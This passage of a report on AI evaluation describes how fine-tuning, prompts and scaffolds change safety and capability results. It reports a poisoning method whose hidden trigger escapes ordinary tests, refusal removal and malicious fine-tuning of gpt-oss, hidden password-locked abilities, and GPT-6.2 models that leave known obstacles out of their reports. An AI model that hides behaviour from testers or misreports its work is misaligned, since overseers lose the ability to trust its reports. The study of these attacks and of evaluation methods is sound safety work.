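where training sets a and b, and the factor of 3 reflects that the task is a more prominent feature of the prompt than the name. In the original 5,000 lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the data requires only that 3a + b = 1. Training tends to prefer small changes, and the solution that minimises a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the behaviour and the name for 0.1. An ordinary question that mentions Michael doesn't involve the number task, so the behaviour barely appears.

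The clean lists contain the task but neither the name nor the behaviour, so they add the requirement that 3a = 0. The solution is now a = 0 and b = 1, so Michael's name alone produces the full effect.

Under this explanation, the clean data must resemble the poisoned data, and the resemblance did matter in the experiments. Unrelated instructions didn't produce the effect on their own, and adding them to a mixture weakened it. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the original lists. The regression is only a possible account of what happens in a language model, but the effect isn't limited to number lists. Clarke and colleagues also found it with bird names and in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

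The experiment most relevant to safety used training examples in which an assistant exploits a flawed scoring rule on a minor task. Each of these examples included an instruction asking for this behaviour. Developers use such instructions so that a model connects the bad behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. The dataset always had 970 examples, but the share showing the exploit varied. When all of them showed it, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When only 20% did, the rate was 15.7%. So about 194 bad examples mixed with clean ones raised the rate more than 970 bad examples alone. With a normal instruction, the rate hardly changed in either case.

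This differs from the 75% threshold for insecure code because the insecure-code study counted bad answers to ordinary questions, and the clean examples reduced those. Clarke and colleagues found the increase only when the trigger was present, so a tester who asked only ordinary questions would pass both of their models, however many answers the test included.

This weakens two common safety checks. Screening each dataset separately can miss an effect that appears only when a developer combines them, and testing a model after training on one dataset doesn't show what will happen when someone adds another. The evidence comes from small models, though, and the rise in misalignment was much smaller than the change in language. In one exception, Clarke and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, reaching 74% in one run.

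### New instructions and new releases

A model's safety results can change with the instruction it is given, even without further training. Clarke and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model on mixed data, and it misbehaved much more often under one instruction than under another.

A new release can also get worse on one safety test while most of its results stay the same. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Its safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), found that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But according to the passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A model might, for example, present a finished analysis without mentioning that a file it needed was missing.

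OpenAI is investigating why the models omit obstacles, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Until the cause is known, it is hard to predict how often they will do this in another company's scaffold.

The models' refusals also vary by version and customer. In early tests, both models were easier to persuade to break their rules than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. It also planned a version of Astra that would refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, for a small group of approved users. A refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" is therefore incomplete without the version, date and type of access.

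### Which results carry over?

The answer depends on the kind of result and on the change. The following table covers results about tendencies.

| Change to the model | Result that may no longer hold | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice | Harmless answers to ordinary questions | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and open models with up to 32 billion weights |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | Refusal of harmful requests | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama models |
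| Adding clean data to poisoned data | Absence of a hidden behaviour | Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B |
| New instructions or answer format | Harmless answers to ordinary questions | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen models |

Evidence of a dangerous ability carries over most reliably, since fine-tuning that makes one copy of a model less capable leaves other copies unchanged. A low score on an ability carries over only to adaptations that are no more effective at drawing out that ability than those the tester tried. Good results on refusals or honesty carry over least reliably, because even a change made for an unrelated purpose can reverse them. Most narrow fine-tuning may well leave them intact, but these studies don't show how often it does, because the researchers mostly chose datasets they suspected would cause trouble.

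The models in the fine-tuning studies are also much smaller or older than the best current models. Emergent misalignment tended to increase with size and ability, which is a reason to expect it in today's larger open-weight models. Careful training or better safeguards could offset this. OpenAI's customers are losing the ability to fine-tune its models, so for them the main risk is a change of prompt, tools or scaffold. Anyone with a few hundred dollars can change the weights of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the refusal rates its developer reports apply only to the version it released.

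## How are models tested when anyone can retrain them?

A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor how people use the model, block accounts and improve its safeguards for every user at once. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When a developer publishes the weights, people can run copies on their own computers, where the developer can't see or stop what they do. The developer can release a safer version later but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

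Users can also train the refusals out of a copy or remove them by editing the weights. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a common label for models altered in this way. A test for misuse therefore has to estimate the highest score a determined person with full access to the weights could reach within their adaptation budget. That score can rise for years after release as methods improve.

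### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They call this method malicious fine-tuning and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expert knowledge, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time.

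The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions with a web browser. The training data included public and internal datasets, as well as laboratory procedures into which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

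They compared the result with o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge about biological threats | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
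| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About the same on average | 3–5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |

The released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. A test of the released version alone would not have shown this ability. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The model remained below the experts at finding errors in procedures, even after training on data made for that purpose.

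Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and the other methods the researchers tried, including supervised fine-tuning, added no more than four points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. In more realistic simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

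Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could perhaps make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system would probably be noticed first.

OpenAI classes a model's biological ability as High if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It had judged o3 below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model also scored as high, or nearly as high, as gpt-oss had before fine-tuning. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

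### What such a test can miss

A worst-case test gives only a lower bound, because someone else might train the model better than the testers did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and incomplete, that their scaffolds were simple, and that further pretraining on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more capable. But they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods, so few outsiders could have trained the model much better at the time. A small developer with a few thousand dollars would learn much less about what a well-funded attacker could do. Attackers also need less skill of their own now, because AI agents like those in PostTrainBench can run much of the training.

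The attacker may not need to pay for all the retraining, either. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, gives the example of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker with few resources could start from those weights. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker excluded this case.

METR made 17 recommendations, some of which changed the test. For example, OpenAI added the training data with planted errors after METR asked for material closer to the test of laboratory procedures. It also corrected an earlier version of that test that had overstated the models' performance. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations. In all, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

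The sixth urgent recommendation was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how far o3 was below the danger level. This is a serious gap because the argument for release relied on o3 being safe enough to serve as a reference.

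A company testing its own product might stop looking for problems once the results support a release, and METR's review only partly eases that concern. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that could be carried out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and removed one passage from its published account at OpenAI's request, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. Outside testers often get limited access, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

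Governments could do some of this testing, but the voluntary safety review that the United States began in 2026 apparently leaves out open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) objects to the exclusion. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke*, defends it, arguing that a review before release can examine a defined product, whereas other people can modify an open-weight model after release. This is a good argument against relying on a test of the released version, but it is less persuasive against a review that includes fine-tuning, because reviewers would fine-tune the model to find out what those other people could achieve.

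### What other developers and users test

Few developers test open-weight models in ways suited to them. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing practices were largely designed for closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. They proposed four approaches, which they call proportional evaluation, and checked whether developers had followed them for 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Developers had followed all four for only one family, and none for most families. These figures count a family of small, weak models the same as one close to the best closed models, so they show what is usual among developers but not how much danger went untested.

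In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind the Tinker training service, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes three kinds of test of its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge, harmful requests, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The third kind of test was a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities.

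On the company's own tests, both models performed similarly to other open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk those models already posed. It also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangers easier to exploit, because the model handles images and sound and is easy to customise. A score alone wouldn't show this, since two models with equal scores can take very different amounts of work to use.

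For future models, Thinking Machines Lab proposes releasing in stages, such as offering monitored access or fine-tuning on its own servers before publishing the weights. The company could then end access if it found a problem. With hosted fine-tuning, it would also see what customers train a model to do, although people planning serious misuse would probably avoid a monitored service.

*Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, points out that companies that run an open-weight model on their own systems become responsible for monitoring it and providing safeguards. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance for such companies, with a list of risks and tests to measure them. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how Scale, which sells training data, used this list to choose four weaknesses to correct in NVIDIA's Nemotron models: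 helping with dangerous requests, profiling people by guessed traits such as religion, wasting tokens, and failing to point out missing facts.

The results show why a company needs to test the settings it will use. Scale measured how readily Nemotron 3.5 Lightning helped with 500 dangerous requests and how often it refused 500 harmless ones that looked similar. Lower scores are better on both measures.

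| Reasoning setting | Risk score before safety training | Risk score after |
|---|---|---|
| On | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Off | 56.4 | 38.1 |

The safety-trained model with reasoning off did worse on safety than the original with reasoning on. A company that turned reasoning off to save money could lose more safety than the training had added. With reasoning on, the training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 8.0% to 12.5%.

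These tests are useful to a company that wants its model to behave well. They don't measure what an attacker could do by retraining the model, and the company itself may weaken the safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes the model.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If a model never learns dangerous facts, removing its refusals won't reveal them. An attacker would have to teach the model those facts, which should take much more data and training than bringing out an ability it already has.

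In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by discarding any that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, such as "pathogen". A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the strict filter would have discarded. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

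The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, versus 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together.

They then attacked the filtered models and compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal calculations when it processes dangerous text.

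| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text | Held | Quickly failed |
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the dangerous topics | Largely held | Failed much sooner |
| Putting a passage that contains the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning and then adding the passage | Failed | Failed |

The second attack lasted about 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so this was a large improvement. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 an hour for each processor. That is far less than the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get, and note that the WMDP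 datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create.

The third attack uses in-context learning. A filtered model can still use a passage about a dangerous topic to answer questions, so a search tool can supply some of what the filter removed. But if the information is that easy to find, a person could often read it without the model's help. The danger is greater when the model can combine many sources or turn them into a working plan, abilities that multiple-choice questions don't test.

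Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection than either alone against several attacks, including few-shot prompts with 16 solved questions. No combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then added a passage to the prompt. The models were small, had no instruction tuning and were weaker than others of their size, so the results may not hold for the large open-weight models released in 2026.

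Merely reducing the material seems to do less. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but after anti-refusal training, gpt-oss performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without specialised knowledge.

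This may make hacking a difficult case, since much of it relies on ordinary programming. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed hacking-related texts from a late stage of training and hacking-related tasks from reinforcement learning before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, but kept general programming material. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

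The removal lowered the score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the failure rate. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the 57-point increase that would otherwise have occurred. General improvement in programming and agent work may account for much of the increase that remained. This would fit OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was a weak agent.

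Moonshot also removed data later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts could not undo what K3 had already learned in pretraining. The 81% and the 90.5% are both scores for models as Moonshot trained them, without any attempt to restore the missing skill. The same starting model can reach at least 90.5% with enough training, so an attacker with suitable exercises might recover some or all of the difference. The tests of *Deep Ignorance* are therefore much better evidence that the effects of data removal can survive fine-tuning, although Moonshot's experiment involved a far more capable model.

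### Is it enough for a release to add little risk?

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes Moonshot as saying it aimed not to release weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. OpenAI and Thinking Machines reasoned similarly about gpt-oss and Inkling. If an attacker can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one prevents little harm. Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, for example, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work.

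In the notation used earlier, the risk that a new model adds to a dangerous task T within budget B is

added(B) = max S(new model, a, T) − max S(best existing model, a, T)

with both maximums taken over adaptations that cost at most B. A fair comparison therefore requires fine-tuning the existing models as well. OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, which probably made it look more dangerous relative to the other open-weight models than it was. That is a cautious error for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it also means that nobody learned how dangerous the existing models could become.

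Fine-tuning could change how K3.1 Pro compares with DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. According to Moonshot's figures, V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test. K3.1 Pro would have scored 4.8 points higher than that without the cuts, but the released version scored 4.7 points lower. Fine-tuning that restored half of what the cuts removed would make the two models about equal, unless someone fine-tuned V4.1-Flash too.

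The choice of existing model for comparison is also open to dispute. OpenAI used o3 without most of its refusals to estimate what attackers could already get by tricking closed models. But a company can withdraw a closed model or block its users, so an open model can be riskier than a closed one with the same abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported. The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare.

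People disagree about how much that preparation depends on open models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a public letter that open weights help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open-weight models were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

The most serious weakness of the added-risk argument is that small additions accumulate. Suppose a score of 60 on a test marks a real danger, the best open model scores 40, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 3 points. Seven releases in a row could each pass, and the last would score 61. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem with their own approach and recommended judging absolute risk as well. An absolute limit of 60 would stop the seventh release, provided its developer had measured the score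 after fine-tuning.

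## How should testers choose configurations, and when must they retest?

A hospital that wants to know whether a model can summarise its patient notes should test the configuration it plans to use, with the same model version, prompt, tools and limits. Searching for a better prompt makes sense only if the hospital would adopt it.

A company whose customers write their own prompts needs the typical score instead. To estimate it, the company should draw many prompts at random from those its customers write. Testing one prompt on more questions is a poor substitute. Suppose that the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 6 points and that the model answers about 70% of questions correctly. A set of 1,000 questions then adds a sampling error of about 1.45 points, and the standard error of the estimate with k prompts is roughly

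√(6²/k + 1.45²)

The uncertainty in the measured score is 6.2 points with one prompt and 1.9 with 25. Keeping one prompt but using 10,000 questions would reduce it only from 6.2 to 6.0. The spread of the 25 scores also shows how reliable the model is across prompts, which the average alone doesn't show.

Someone assessing the risk of misuse needs the highest score the model can reach, which takes a deliberate search to find. That score would be a poor guide for the hospital, because its staff won't use the configuration that produced it.

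### Comparing models after equal training

A company that intends to fine-tune a model needs to know which candidate will perform best after fine-tuning. One model may lead on a benchmark because its developer trained it on similar tasks, and that lead may disappear once the company fine-tunes every candidate on its own data.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of training on the test task in 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. Developers can train on the test task without cheating with the test questions, for instance by adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data or choosing that data by its effect on benchmark scores.

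The researchers compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. They estimated the computation used to pretrain each model as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. They then fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · (1 for a newer model, 0 for an older one)

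Here r is the accuracy of guessing, c is the point where scores start to rise above r, and α is how fast they rise. The number θ is the newer models' average lead over older ones with the same pretraining compute.

Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the formula again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

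| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before fine-tuning | Lead after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither of the remaining leads was statistically significant. The researchers also created similar leads by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned both groups further, each lead fell to 0.6 points.

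The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more, and memorised test answers probably don't explain their advantage. On two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they had no significant lead when the researchers scored each possible answer by its probability as a continuation of the text. They led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the prompt listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU's does.

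The newer models may still have been better for users. The comparison holds pretraining computation constant, and newer models are often smaller and trained on more text. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, using similar pretraining computation, and it is much cheaper to run.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning each model on a benchmark's training data before the test raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. A company choosing a model for its own task can therefore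 rely more on a public benchmark's ranking if the models were fine-tuned before the test.

The improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks. The researchers left out six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as when more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. They also didn't test any model with more than 14 billion parameters.

The choice of training data also complicates testing. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

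Their alternative needs only one labelled example. Reinforcement learning on that example first teaches the model the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and the training rewards answers that match its most common answer to that question. After this training, the choice of example changed scores by less than one point.

Wang and Heckel used the method to compare pretrained Qwen models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. For the 7-billion-weight models, the fine-tuned versions' average lead shrank from 27 points in the published results to almost nothing. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept an advantage, which fits the earlier evidence that distillation can teach new abilities. The scores were very similar when Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, which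 suggests that practising on the test questions without the answers did not invalidate the results.

Giving each model the same training is a fair way to choose one to adapt. It is the wrong test for a buyer who will use the model as released, because that buyer benefits from whatever preparation the developer has done. It also doesn't find the best score each model can reach, since one model may respond better to a method the comparison left out.

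### METR's procedure for finding the best score

METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. The guidelines require separate development and test tasks. Testers use the development tasks to improve the model's prompts, training and scaffold, then measure the result on the test tasks.

Testers begin with basic elicitation. If necessary, they fine-tune the model to reliably follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. They also give it the best available scaffold, which must at least let it reason in writing, run commands and manage tasks too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they use the one that performs best.

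The testers then run the development tasks and find out why the model failed. METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others.

| Failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it | Fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success |
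| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to improve the model or scaffold | Count it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the most important cases | Count it as a failure, unless the testers chose to treat all such cases as spurious |

Testers repeat this process until they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major cause of failure. They may stop sooner if they have addressed the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing.

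Keeping the test tasks separate from the development tasks prevents testers from adding a special fix for each test task the model fails. Testers may still correct a software fault that first appears during the final test, because such a fault is not evidence of the model's ability. If the model does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the testers may have fitted their changes too closely to the development tasks.

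Someone then reads every test run that scored below the maximum and records why. Erratic scores on repeated attempts at one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, might mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that the software sometimes crashes. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If testers exclude or repeat runs because of spurious failures, the total score shouldn't fall, and a large drop would be evidence that they were manipulating the result.

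An accompanying protocol, also from METR (2024), recommends letting an agent spend at least twice as much on computation as it would cost to pay a person for the task. Testers who want to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold have to repeat the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval is below it. Otherwise, they should treat the model as above the threshold. They also need to correct for checking the results along the way, since a tester who keeps going until the interval is low enough will sometimes succeed by luck. METR designed the protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars.

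The main weakness is that testers must use judgement to sort the failures. Counting a refusal as a success is reasonable if the model could clearly have done the task, but it overstates the model's ability if the model would have failed anyway. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

### Can testers find an ability they know is there?

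METR suggested checking an elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a secret word. Because the testers know what the model can do with the password, they can see how much of that ability their methods recover without it.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used this approach to compare several methods. The researchers built password-locked models, as well as models in which they hid the ability more thoroughly through circuit breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the network's activations, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. The researchers therefore recommended fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it. They also found that combining methods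 helped.

These results are good evidence that prompting can miss an ability the model has, but weaker evidence of how often testers miss natural abilities. A planted ability is complete before the researchers hide it, so a method only has to undo the hiding. A natural ability may be only partly developed, and no password would reveal how well the model could eventually do. Natural abilities may also be easier to find, because usually nobody has deliberately trained the model not to show them.

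### Safety margins

To allow for later improvements, a tester can add a safety margin to the measured score and compare the total with the danger threshold.

METR's protocol gives one way to do this. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as those in the level before. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get a total L. The model's score in hours is

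H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100% of the shortest tasks, then on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% as they get longer, and on none of the longest. These success rates add up to 3.34, which gives a score of 4^3.34 / 60, or 1.7 hours. If the tester expects better prompts and scaffolds to add 0.5 to the total over the next year, the adjusted score is 4^3.84 / 60, or 3.4 hours. With a danger threshold of 3 hours, this margin would change the model's result from a pass to a fail.

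The 0.5 in this example is invented. Choosing a real margin is hard because the gains measured after earlier tests varied greatly with the starting point and the task. A tester who has already fine-tuned the model and used a strong scaffold can justify a smaller margin than one who has only tried a few prompts. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the margin also has to cover years of fine-tuning by other people.

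Critics can fairly object that a margin is only a forecast, since no search can prove that it has found a model's best possible performance, and a new method such as reasoning training can overturn the forecast. Experience with one model also may not apply to the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. It has begun to standardise its elicitation experiments so that its teams can learn from one another's results.

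A decision about release doesn't require the certainty that the objection rules out. It is more useful to ask whether another capable team could quickly improve on the result. METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically and that they consider the margin sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, and someone later compares the forecast with what the model turned out to do. If later scores stay within the margin for model after model, that is good reason to trust the testers' next margin.

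Sometimes a tester should decline to give an upper limit on a model's capabilities. When METR tested OpenAI's first o1 models in 2024, small changes to the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended. METR concluded that it couldn't confidently put a limit on what the models could do.

### Reporting the scaffold

Readers need to know which configurations the testers used to judge a search for the best score or to compare two models' scores. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that scores on long agent tasks are valid for comparing models only if the testers disclose the scaffold. They cite an experiment in which automatic changes to the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. A reader who saw only the two scores could easily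 credit the gain to a better model.

They also ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software-repair tasks, with two runs of each combination. The minimal scaffold could not compress the context or recover from errors. The improved one could do both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
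|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model scored highest in one of the scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by at most 5 points. The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models.

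That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. The researchers compared models with similar scores, using scaffolds that ranged from deliberately basic to elaborate. These choices made a large ratio likely, and the researchers don't claim that it applies elsewhere. They also counted six ranking reversals among nine possible comparisons, but three of the six are less secure because they depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts. The case for disclosing the scaffold holds even if the scaffold matters less than the model, because a scaffold can change a score by as much as the difference between two competing models.

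Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" to accompany every published score. It would record the computing environment and limits, the tools, the model's context and memory, the rules for retrying and stopping, the logs, the checks on answers, and the model's permissions. Testers would compare models either in one fixed scaffold or in a grid that varies both model and scaffold. The smallest useful grid has two models and two scaffolds, and keeps the tasks and all other settings the same.

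Using a single scaffold would make comparisons simpler but have the same drawback as HELM's fixed prompts. Testing a grid of scaffolds takes more runs but can show whether a ranking holds across them. A report that estimates risk should also state the adaptation budget and how many configurations the testers tried, because readers can't tell from the winning scaffold alone how hard the testers searched.

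### When must a developer test again?

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other adequate means. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

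The code requires providers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the code requires these methods to reduce the risk that testers underestimate a model or that the model deceives them. The methods must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the way the provider expects people to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds, prompts and more computation per answer.

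The provider must then apply a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code's reasons for the margin include weak elicitation and later improvements in ability, but the provider chooses and justifies the size. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the provider must explain how it elicited the model's abilities, give the test results and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

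A provider must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case. The code's examples cover most of the changes that can make an old result unreliable.

| What has changed | Example |
|---|---|
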